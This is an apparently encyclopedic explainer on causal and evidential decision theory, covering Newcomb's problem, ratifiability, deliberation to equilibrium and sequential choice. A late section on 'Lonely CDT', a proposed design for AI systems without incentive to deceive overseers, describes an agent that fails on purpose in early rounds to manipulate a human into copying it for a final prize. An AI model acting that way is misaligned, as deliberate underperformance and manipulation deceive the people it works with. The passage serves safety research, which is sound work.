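# Causal decision theory over time: choosing act by act and choosing by policy

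## Acts, policies and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result from its choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. The standard statements of this rule concern a single choice, but an agent that exists over time makes many choices and has to apply the rule afresh to each. The resulting acts may differ from those it would have picked if it had settled everything at the start. Much of the difficulty arises because, by the time the agent acts, other people may have already reacted to what they expected it to do.

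### Expected utility

A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The example and its numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Her credence in rain, which is her degree of belief expressed as a probability, is 0.6. A utility is a number that measures how strongly she prefers an outcome. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with her hands free has 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by her credence that the act will lead to that outcome. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home gives 0 with credence 0.6 and 10 with credence 0.4, so its expected utility is 4, and she should take the umbrella.

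The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose her utilities were 4, 2 and 8. She would still rank the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4, because getting wet is no longer so much worse than carrying the umbrella. Utility is not money, and it need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give $100 to charity than spend it on dinner has a higher utility for the gift.

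Carrying an umbrella does not keep the rain away, so the walker can use the same credence in rain for both acts. A student deciding whether to study cannot do the same with passing her exam, because studying makes passing more likely. If she treats passing as fixed, she may reason that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and so decide not to study. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. When she weighs the outcomes with those figures, studying is the better choice.

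An agent therefore needs to ask how likely each outcome is on the supposition that it performs the act, and there are two ways to interpret that supposition. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it does not cause the next toss to do so. An act can likewise be evidence for a fact the agent cares about without causing it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. Under CDT, only what the act would bring about counts. The two rules agree in the student's case, since studying is good news about the exam because it helps her pass.

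### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the rules disagree is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor (a person or device that forecasts what the agent will do) put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor has been right about nearly everyone so far, and the agent knows all of this.

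| | The opaque box holds $1,000,000 | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who brought the problem into print, set out an argument for each choice in a column that Martin Gardner published as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). (Tossing a coin is no way out. In Nozick's telling the predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.)

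The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. When the agent chooses, the opaque box already contains $1,000,000 or nothing, and the choice cannot change that. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing therefore "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state. CDT also favours two-boxing, because the choice does not affect the contents and the agent therefore uses the same credence that the box is full for both acts. Whatever that credence is, the expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. At a credence of one half, the expected values are $501,000 for two-boxing and $500,000 for one-boxing. The several formal versions of CDT agree here.

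EDT's argument for taking one box is that it has the higher expected return. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the predictor is right, and values money in proportion to the amount. If the agent takes one box, the expected return is $950,000. If it takes both, the chance of getting the million falls to 5%, and the expected return is $51,000. Schwarz works through these figures in pounds. One-boxing has the higher expected return whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

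Defenders of one-boxing can also point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000, while most of those who took two left with $1,000. Defenders of two-boxing accept this, and Nozick notes that they fully expect to leave with only $1,000 themselves, but they dispute what it proves. Schwarz points out that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket will not make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers already had a full box in front of them when they chose, so they took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

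Schwarz also asks us to imagine that the agent has a friend who helped prepare the boxes and will signal which choice would be better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows what a well-informed and well-meaning adviser would recommend without looking for the signal. A one-boxer has to explain why it is right to ignore such advice.

Nozick uses a medical example to argue against relying on the correlation. A man does not know which of two men was his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic life to a career in baseball, but becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene, so he signs up to play baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's parentage was settled long ago and his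 choice of career only changes his estimate of it. But he cautions that whatever makes the baseball case easy and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on the comparison must explain why one is less clear than the other. The same applies to one-boxers who compare Newcomb's problem to one in which the agent moves first and in full view.

Both arguments have many supporters. Of the first 148 readers who sent a solution to Gardner's column, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both.

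### A copy in the next cell

The same conflict can arise without a predictor. Two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether the other confesses (five years instead of eight) or stays silent (none instead of one). Yet both serve less time if both stay silent (one year each) than if both confess (five years each). Now suppose the other prisoner is an exact copy, who thinks the same way and will almost certainly make the same choice. Staying silent is then strong evidence that the copy is staying silent too, so EDT favours it. Under CDT the prisoner confesses, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's.

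Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. He restated the dilemma with Newcomb's payoffs, so that each prisoner may take $1,000 and each receives $1 million if and only if the other does not take the $1,000. For each prisoner, the other's decision plays the role of the prediction, because the prisoner cannot affect it and it is evidence of what the prisoner will do. Nothing else in the original story is essential, according to Lewis. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction.

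An exact copy is not essential either. One good way to predict someone's choice is to watch a replica of them in the same situation, and the most readily available replica is usually another person in the same position. That person will be a poor likeness, but may be good enough, since an accuracy slightly above one half is enough for the two arguments to conflict. Lewis's reply to readers who would rather not trust their intuitions about boxes and predictors was that prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

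The predictor, then, stands for ordinary people who anticipate what we will do. Some do so only in Lewis's thin sense, by being similar to us and facing a similar choice. Others do so deliberately, as when a lender judges whether a borrower means to repay or a firm guesses how a competitor would respond to a price cut. These people are much less accurate than Newcomb's predictor, and they often rely on past conduct, which the agent could affect at the time. But they act on what they expect a person to do before that person does it, and the extreme accuracy in the thought experiments isolates that feature.

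### Acts, plans and policies

Newcomb's problem has one choice point, a moment when the agent selects an act. In models that divide time into numbered rounds, the usual word is "timestep". The umbrella example can show what changes with more choice points if the walker makes a second decision at noon, after looking at the sky.

```
Morning: choose
├── take the umbrella
│   ├── noon, dark sky:  choose to walk on or turn back
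│   └── noon, clear sky: choose to walk on or turn back
└── leave the umbrella
    ├── noon, dark sky:  choose to walk on or turn back
    └── noon, clear sky: choose to walk on or turn back
```

An act is a single selection at one choice point, such as taking the umbrella. A plan names one act for each choice point, such as "take the umbrella, then walk on". With two options in the morning and two at noon, the walker has four plans. A policy specifies an act for every history of observations she might have, such as "leave the umbrella, then walk on if the sky is clear and turn back if it is dark". She has eight policies, four of which are equivalent to plans because they prescribe the same act at noon whatever she sees.

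The walker can list all eight policies in a table, work out the expected utility of each from where she stands in the morning, and choose one. Or she can move through the tree, choosing at each fork with what she knows by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats the relation between the table and the tree as controversial, and opens its discussion with Ulysses. He is about to sail past the sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay on their island for ever. He would most like to sail past unbound, hear the song and go home, but he foresees that his later self would not carry out this plan, because once he heard the song he would stay. So he has his crew tie him to the mast and accepts the humiliation.

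Ulysses's plan conflicts with his later choices because what he wants changes, which is not very puzzling. The predictor raises a harder possibility, in which an agent's plan and acts conflict even though the agent wants the same thing throughout. A plan can have effects before anyone acts on it, because other people may detect it and respond. Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner noticed this and said their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it had done so before they heard of the problem, they would take both boxes, since their deliberations could no longer make any difference. If the forecast was still to come when they began thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on taking one box so that the predictor would detect their intention. A few added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick thought these readers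 underestimated the predictor.

When the time comes to choose, an agent who follows CDT has reason to take both boxes, because the prediction has already been made and taking both yields an extra $1,000. Yet if asked beforehand which plan would have the best effects if the predictor read it and the agent carried it out, the same agent would choose taking one box. It may not be able to act on that answer later. Some philosophers propose that the agent commit itself in advance. Others propose updateless choice, in which the agent chooses a whole policy before making any observations and follows it afterwards. Before considering any remedy, we need to ask whether an agent that chooses the causally best act at every choice point also follows the causally best plan. This question applies to long sequences of choices as well as to a single pair of boxes.

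## How causal decision theory scores an act

To compare an agent's acts with its plans, we first need a precise way to score each act. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for causal decision theory (CDT), all of which follow the same steps. The agent supposes that it performs an act, adjusts its credences to fit the supposition, and averages the utilities of the outcomes with those credences. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2022) puts evidential decision theory (EDT) in the same family because it differs from CDT only in how the agent supposes the act.

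### Learning of an act and bringing it about

Under EDT, the agent supposes an act as though it had just learned that it will perform it. The score of an act A is

```
V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)
```

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and u(O) is the utility of each. P(O | A) is the agent's credence in O conditional on A, which is its credence that A and O are both true, divided by its credence in A.

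Under CDT, an agent evaluates an act by supposing that it brings the act about. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses a watch to illustrate how this differs from learning that the act has happened. If someone unsure of their own wealth learns that they own a Rolex and not a Timex, that is evidence that they are rich, since mostly rich people buy Rolexes. But buying a Rolex instead of a Timex would make them poorer, because a Rolex costs more.

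Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, gave a formula for this second kind of supposition. They were developing a suggestion that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis. For each act, the agent considers sentences of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen". Such a sentence is a counterfactual, and its symbol is A □→ O. The score is

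```
U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O)
```

This works only if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, and you should give each zero credence. The formula then gives this terrible bet a score of zero, the same as declining it.

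Lewis's version avoids the problem. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), he used what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The score is

```
U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)
```

A dependency hypothesis can specify chances as well as definite outcomes. For the coin bet, K would give equal chances of losing $99 or $100 if the agent accepts, so accepting scores −$99.50. The agent uses the same credence in K for every act, even if one of the acts would be evidence for K.

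Brian Skyrms used nearly the same formula, but for him K specifies all the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. The agent then averages over the factors C that it can influence:

```
U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K & A) × u(C, K, A)
```

Skyrms wanted to avoid relying on unexplained counterfactuals because they are ambiguous. Someone at the edge of a cliff might reason that if she were to jump, she would be wearing a parachute, since she would never jump without one. This is a "backtracking" counterfactual, in which supposing the act changes what came before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example to show how an agent should not deliberate. In Newcomb's problem the equivalent is "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the box would be full". An agent who used that counterfactual in Gibbard and Harper's formula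 would take one box. The formula favours two-boxing only if supposing the act leaves the past as it was. Dorst concludes that anyone attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

Howard Sobel and James Joyce allowed for the possibility that even the chances are indeterminate. They used a method called imaging. The agent takes each way the world might be, or possible world, and moves its probability to nearby worlds in which the agent performs A. This produces a new set of credences, P_A, and the score is the average utility of the worlds W:

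```
U(A) = Σ P_A(W) × u(W)
```

If the agent is certain that its acts have no causal influence on some state of affairs, imaging leaves its credence in that state unchanged.

The interventionist version uses a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The expression do(a) means that something outside the model sets the act variable to a, which changes the variable's effects accordingly but not its causes.

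```
U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)
```

In a simple model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's way of thinking causes both the prediction and the choice. Setting the choice from outside deletes the arrow leading into it in the causal diagram, so the agent's credences about the prediction and the contents of the box stay the same. The result depends on the diagram, however. Wolfgang Spohn drew one that treats the decision and its execution as separate variables, and argued that CDT then recommends one-boxing.

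Gallow proves that the first four formulas agree under certain conditions. The two most general ones, Lewis's and the imaging version, agree when there is a fact about what the chances would be after each act and the agent has no evidence about the future that bypasses those chances, such as a trustworthy forecast of how a fair coin will land. For Gibbard and Harper's formula to agree with them, each act must also have a determinate outcome. Lewis thought that the versions "have more in common than meets the eye". Armendt agrees that they are alike in spirit but thinks their differences are philosophically significant.

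### Newcomb's problem with a credence of p

Let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box contains the million, and let utility be proportional to money. Under CDT the scores are

```
U(one box)   = p × 1,000,000
U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000
              = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

The same p appears in both scores, so taking both boxes is 1,000 ahead, as before. Under EDT the agent needs two credences. Let p₁ be its credence that the box is full given that it takes one box, and p₂ its credence that the box is full given that it takes both:

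```
V(one box)   = p₁ × 1,000,000
V(both boxes) = p₂ × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

One-boxing scores higher whenever p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.001.

The agent has to divide up the possibilities carefully. Suppose it lists them as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and gives the first a credence of 95% for both acts. One-boxing would then score 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000, which are EDT's figures. This wrongly treats the accuracy of the prediction as independent of the act. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. Lewis avoids the error by allowing only dependency hypotheses. Gibbard and Harper's formula avoids it too. The agent's credence that the prediction would be right if it took one box is p, and its credence that the prediction would be right if it took both is 1 − p, so two-boxing is again ahead by 1,000.

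The value of p depends partly on what the agent expects to do. Suppose the agent believes the predictor is right 95% of the time, whichever choice people make, and let x be its credence that it will take one box. Then p = 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x).

| Credence that it will take one box | Score of one box | Score of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | 951,000 |

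An agent that is sure it will take one box expects far more money from either act than an agent that is sure it will take both. The scores therefore depend heavily on the agent's credences about its own choice, but in this problem taking both boxes scores higher whatever those credences are.

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have credences about its own acts while it is still deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Isaac Levi's view as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Levi rejected both EDT and Joyce's CDT for allowing such credences. Joyce replied that CDT does not need them, since only EDT's formula divides by the credence in the act. He also argued that a deliberating agent may reasonably have credences about any event, including its own acts. If it does, then in some decision problems those credences determine which act scores higher.

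### Death in Damascus

The standard example is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper adapted from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book that names a city, and the man will die if and only if he is in that city at the appointed time. The entry is weeks old and based on a very reliable prediction, and nothing the man does now can change it. But whichever city he chooses, his choice is strong evidence that the book names that city.

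To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the prediction is never wrong, and give survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. Let x be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says "Aleppo" is then also x. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book says "Damascus", and staying saves him if it says "Aleppo":

```
U(Aleppo)   = 1 − x
U(Damascus) = x
```

The man should therefore go to whichever city he thinks he is less likely to visit. In Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, a wiki entry about the case, he starts with a credence of 0.01% that he would travel to Aleppo. He concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city and flees to Aleppo, where he calculates that he has a 99.99% chance of surviving. But once he has decided to go there, x is close to 1, and the same formula gives Aleppo a score close to 0. If he changes his mind, the scores reverse again.

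In the simplest version of CDT, the man acts on the credences he has when he begins to deliberate. This rule always gives an answer, but here the answer depends on a credence that he gives up as soon as he accepts the answer.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey introduced the concept of ratifiability, which identifies the trouble. An act is ratifiable if it still maximises expected utility once the agent is confident of choosing it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes U(B ‖ A) for the causal expected utility the agent would give to B after irrevocably deciding on A. Act A is ratifiable when U(A ‖ A) is at least as high as U(B ‖ A) for every alternative B.

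In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent that has settled on one box is confident that the opaque box is full, but taking both would still give it $1,000 more. Jeffrey, who defended a version of EDT, used ratifiability to explain why an agent should take both boxes without adding causation to the theory. He later conceded that, even with ratifiability, EDT and CDT still disagree in some cases.

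In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. One suggestion is that the man should toss a coin. If Death can predict that he will toss it but not how it will land, the two cities are equally likely to be in the book. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing the coin then all score one half, so tossing the coin is ratifiable. Joyce does not think this solves the general problem. Someone could penalise the man for using a coin, and he could ignore the result after seeing it. Randomising also does not help in some cases with no ratifiable act, because the coin has no bearing on the fact the agent is unsure about.

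### Deliberating until the credences settle

Another approach is to let the man keep thinking. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a series of steps. At each step the agent calculates the scores, becomes more confident that it will perform the acts that score above its current average, and less confident that it will perform the others. It then recalculates. One rule of this kind, for positive scores, is

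```
new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)
```

where U(status quo) is the average score of the acts, weighted by the agent's credence that it will perform each one. For the man in Damascus this average is x(1 − x) + (1 − x)x, or 2x(1 − x). His new credence in going to Aleppo is x(1 − x) divided by 2x(1 − x), which is one half. So a man who starts at 0.01% reaches one half in a single step. At that point both cities have a score of one half and further thought changes nothing. He has reached an equilibrium.

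Philosophers disagree about what he should do next. Joyce holds that he may go to either city, since neither scores higher than the other. He might regret his choice afterwards, but Joyce does not think this makes the choice irrational. Frank Arntzenius also expects deliberation to end with credence divided between the acts, but he counts the regret against the rationality of whichever act results. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both positions because they think deliberation ought to settle on an act.

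Deliberating to equilibrium can lead to a different result from looking for a ratifiable act. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take one of three boxes after a predictor has filled them according to its forecast:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the red box | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take the green box | £130 | £70 | £100 |
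| Take the transparent box | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely, the red box scores highest, at about £103. But an agent confident of taking red would prefer green, and one confident of taking green would prefer the transparent box. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, since an agent sure of taking it expects £100 from every box. Yet if an agent that trusts the predictor completely starts with equal credences and follows Skyrms's rule, it ends with a credence of two thirds that it will take red and one third that it will take green. The red and green boxes then score £110 each, while the transparent box scores £100.

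### Egan's objection

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that cases like these are counterexamples to CDT. In one of them, which Joyce analyses with numbers, you are aiming a gun at King Alfred. If you kill him, a golden age follows (utility 10). If you miss, he will have you tortured (−10). If you do not shoot, nothing changes (0). In your population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to kill but also makes their hands tremble, so that they would miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

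Your initial credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, so shooting scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, while refraining scores 0. According to Egan, CDT therefore requires you to shoot. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, and Egan holds that the only rational choice is to refrain.

Joyce rejects both claims. On his account, CDT requires you to evaluate acts by your current credences, but it does not require you to act on the evaluation until you have taken in all the available evidence about what your acts would cause. Your preference for shooting is such evidence. Finding that you prefer to shoot should make you more confident that you will shoot and therefore that you have the lesion, which should make you less willing to shoot. If you then lean towards refraining, you should become less confident that you have the lesion, and so more willing to shoot. You reach equilibrium when your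 credence that you have the lesion is one half. Shooting and refraining then both score 0, and you may do either.

This shows that CDT need not require shooting, but Joyce still permits it, so his view will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Egan that shooting is irrational. Gallow and David Barnett have made a suggestion that comes even closer to the verdict Egan rejects. When two acts are both unratifiable, they suggest, the agent should choose the one that falls short of its alternative by less. With Joyce's figures, an agent confident of shooting expects shooting to be 5 worse than refraining, and an agent confident of refraining expects refraining to be 7.5 worse than shooting. On this proposal, the agent should therefore shoot.

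Fusco's answer to a different objection also relies on CDT's scores depending on what the agent expects to do. Suppose an agent is confident in a theory on which the laws of nature are deterministic. In the first of two problems, the agent wins a prize for raising its hand if the theory is true, or for keeping its hand down if the theory is false, so it seems the agent should raise its hand. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the million depends on whether the early universe was in a state that, under the theory, leads to a raised hand. Keeping the hand down earns an extra thousand, so under CDT the agent should keep it down. Elga proved that no single set of credences supports both answers if supposing an act never gives credence to combinations that the laws rule out. Fusco replies that the agent should use different credences in the two problems. The prizes on offer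 are evidence about what the agent will do, and it should take that evidence into account before calculating the scores.

### When several acts are ratifiable

Some problems have more than one ratifiable act. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, distinguishes two views of what an agent may then choose. Permissive CDT allows any ratifiable act. Best-equilibrium CDT allows only the best ratifiable act, ranking each by the expected utility it would have if the agent were confident of choosing it.

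A choice that forms the second half of one of Schwarz's examples separates the two views. An agent may press a button or leave it alone, and a predictor that the agent trusts completely has already arranged the payoffs:

| | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | $10 | $12 |
| Do not press | $0 | $12 |

Both acts are ratifiable. An agent that is sure it will press expects $10 from pressing and nothing from not pressing. An agent that is sure it will not press expects $12 either way. Permissive CDT therefore allows both acts, while best-equilibrium CDT requires the agent not to press. If the agent initially gives any credence to having been predicted to press, pressing has the higher score, and the agent grows more confident that it will press as it deliberates.

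| Version of CDT | Newcomb's problem | Death in Damascus | The button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on initial credences | Take both boxes | Go to the city he thinks he is less likely to visit | Press |
| Deliberate to equilibrium | Take both boxes | Either city, on Joyce's view | Press |
| Permissive CDT | Take both boxes | Choose neither city | Press or do not press |
| Best-equilibrium CDT | Take both boxes | Choose neither city | Do not press |

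Schwarz accepts that the man in Damascus will end up in one city or the other, but distinguishes choosing an act from merely performing it. On this view, an agent with no ratifiable act should remain undecided, and some process other than rational choice will then determine what it does.

An agent that follows best-equilibrium CDT gets $12 in the button case, whereas one that deliberates its way to pressing gets $10. But Schwarz points out that one ratifiable act can be better than another merely because choosing it is better news about the options the agent already has. Not pressing is evidence that the predictor arranged the generous payoffs, but it does not cause them. An agent that follows permissive CDT can defend pressing by arguing that it pays at least as much as not pressing, whatever the predictor did.

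## What a causal agent maximises at each timestep

The scores described so far rank the acts open to an agent at a single choice point. An agent that faces a series of choices calculates new scores at each one. This is naturally described as optimising timestep by timestep, though that phrase could mean several things.

Suppose an agent can invest at a cost of 2. If it does, it can harvest a crop worth 5 at the next timestep. Otherwise, there will be no crop.

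- On the one-step reading, the agent maximises only the payoff that arrives at the present timestep. Investing gives −2 and not investing gives 0, so it does not invest.
- On the look-ahead reading, the agent judges its present act by the effect on all later utility, and forecasts its own later choices. It expects to harvest, so investing scores −2 + 5 = 3, and it invests.
- On the whole-plan reading, the agent compares "invest, then harvest" (3), "invest, then leave the crop" (−2) and "do not invest" (0). It picks the first and carries it out.

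CDT fits the look-ahead reading. Every formula for CDT assigns utilities to outcomes, and an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, however late it comes. An agent may care only about the present moment, but CDT does not require this. The agent can still choose only among present acts. Lewis's dependency hypotheses, for instance, are about how things depend on what the agent does now. The harvest is a later choice, so the agent can only predict it. If its credence that it would harvest after investing is q, then the expected utility of investing is 5q − 2, and it should invest only if q is above 0.4. An agent that chooses a whole plan does not need q, because it chooses the investment and the harvest together.

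### Working backwards

An agent usually forecasts its own choices by backward induction. It starts with the last choice point, works out what it would choose there, and replaces that choice with its value. Then it moves back one step and repeats this until it reaches the present.

Suppose the agent also learns, after investing, whether the season is good. Until then, its credence in a good season is 0.6. In a bad season, harvesting costs more than the crop is worth.

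```
Invest (−2)
├── good season (0.6): harvest (+5) or leave the crop (0)
└── bad season (0.4):  harvest (−1) or leave the crop (0)
Do not invest (0)
```

At the last choice points, the agent would harvest in a good season, for a payoff of 5, and leave the crop in a bad one, for a payoff of 0. Before the agent knows the season, its expected payoff after investing is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. Subtracting the cost of 2 gives investing a score of 1, so the agent invests.

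The same method can be used to value information. Suppose a forecaster offers to reveal the season before the agent invests, for a fee of 0.5. A one-step maximiser would never pay, because the forecast brings in nothing at the timestep when the agent buys it. An agent that looks ahead would pay, because the forecast lets it invest only in a good season. It then expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, or 1.3 after the fee, compared with 1 without the forecast. The model agent in *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) intervenes on some variables in each period and observes others, and it too values the observations because they help it choose better later.

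### When the agent will want something else

In these examples the later self wants what the earlier self wants, so the agent can easily forecast its later choices. Suppose instead that the agent counts present payoffs in full but every future payoff at a third of its size. The day before it can invest, the cost and the harvest both lie in the future, so investing is worth (−2 + 5)/3 = 1 and the agent plans to invest. On the day itself, the cost is immediate, so investing is worth −2 + 5/3, or about −0.33, and the agent refuses.

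A naive agent does not foresee this. If it can invest on any day, it may plan every evening to invest in the morning and never do so. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse, so it does not count on the investment. It looks for the best course that it would actually follow, which may include restricting its later options, as Ulysses did. (A resolute agent would carry out the earlier plan regardless.)

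A sophisticated agent chooses by backward induction. A CDT agent that knows how its tastes will change should do the same, because its later choices affect what its present act would bring about. A naive agent may apply the CDT formula correctly, but with a false forecast of its own behaviour.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of inconsistency in the 1950s. Research in experimental psychology suggests that it is common in people and other animals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). The entry describes someone who wants to save for retirement but prefers one more indulgence first whenever a chance to save approaches. The preference changes because the discount rate changes as a payoff gets nearer. If the agent instead halved the value of a payoff for every step of delay, investing would be worth 0.25 the day before and 0.5 on the day.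 Both payoffs would grow in proportion as the day approached, so the agent would never change its mind.

An EDT agent with the same changing discount rate would reverse its plan on the same day. Nobody predicts the investor's behaviour, and its acts are evidence only for what they cause, so EDT and CDT assign the same scores. The conflict is between the investor's earlier and later selves. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) notes that a strict enough notion of rationality may lead us to split such an agent into "multiple selves", each with its own tastes.

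An agent whose preferences stay the same can also end up worse off through a series of choices. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man wears a device that runs an electric current through his body. Each week he may permanently turn it up by one setting for $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher, but the top setting is excruciating and he would much rather be back at zero. These preferences form a loop, so no set of utilities can represent them. If he had a utility for stopping at each setting, and the top were worse than zero, at least one increase would have to make him worse off. An agent with such utilities could look ahead, find the best setting and stop there.

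### An agent that ignores its influence on its later selves

The blog post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a variant of CDT, "Lonely CDT" (LCDT), that deliberately leaves out part of this forecast. It is a design for AI systems that would have no incentive to deceive their overseers. An LCDT agent uses a causal diagram that marks every decision by every agent. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in each path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then treats those decisions as independent of what it does now and assigns them fixed probabilities.

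The post contrasts the two theories with a game in which an agent earns a point each time it makes the same choice as a human. The agent knows the human's choice in every round except the last, which carries a much larger prize. In the last round, the human will copy the agent if it has got every earlier round wrong, and will otherwise choose at random. A CDT agent fails on purpose until the last round and then collects the large prize. An LCDT agent ignores its influence on the human and on its own later choices, so it matches the human whenever it can.

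An LCDT agent is still not a one-step maximiser. It can pursue distant consequences as long as the causal path to them does not run through someone's decision. The post describes an agent that starts building a factory because it thinks its later self will probably continue. In the harvest example, an LCDT agent with a fixed credence q that it will choose to harvest also invests when q is above 0.4. CDT and LCDT differ when the agent can influence q. Suppose it has already invested and can set a reminder that lowers its payoff by 1 but would raise its chance of harvesting from one half to certainty. Under CDT, the higher chance of harvesting is worth 2.5, so the agent sets the reminder. Under LCDT, the reminder is worth nothing because the agent assumes it cannot affect its later decision.

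This assumption can make the agent's picture of the world inconsistent. One commenter imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. The agent would have to predict that the person would keep steering the kite after it was gone. A defender of the proposal agreed but replied that the inconsistency arises only when the agent makes a decision, and does not affect how it learns about the world. Another commenter thought that LCDT would severely impair an agent that has to make plans with many steps, though how severely would depend on the fixed probabilities. If these probabilities imply that the agent will do nothing after the present step, it has no reason to begin anything it would need to finish later.

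### A formula for repeated causal choice

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, turned the look-ahead reading into a formula. At each timestep their agent performs an act a and receives a percept e, which is an observation with a utility u(e). The history h records all earlier acts and percepts. There is also a hidden state s, which the agent cannot observe directly and which may influence both its percepts and its acts. In Newcomb's problem, s is whether the opaque box is full. The causal value of act a after history h is

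```
V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h′, a′)]
```

The sum runs over the possible percepts e. The new history h′ is h with a and e added, and a′ is the policy's act after h′. The value is zero once the agent's lifetime is over. The formula adds the utility of the next percept to the value of everything that follows, assuming the agent keeps following its policy. Sequential CDT requires a policy that gives the highest-value act after every history, so the agent never plans an act that it would reject when the time came. In the simple harvest example, investing has a value of −2 + V(invested, harvest) = −2 + 5 = 3.

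Everitt and colleagues fix the end of the agent's lifetime in advance because a moving horizon would make the agent's plans inconsistent. Suppose an agent cares only about today and tomorrow, and may take a small reward on Tuesday or wait for a large one on Wednesday. On Monday it plans to take the small reward, since Wednesday is beyond its horizon. On Tuesday it decides to wait, because Wednesday is now within its horizon.

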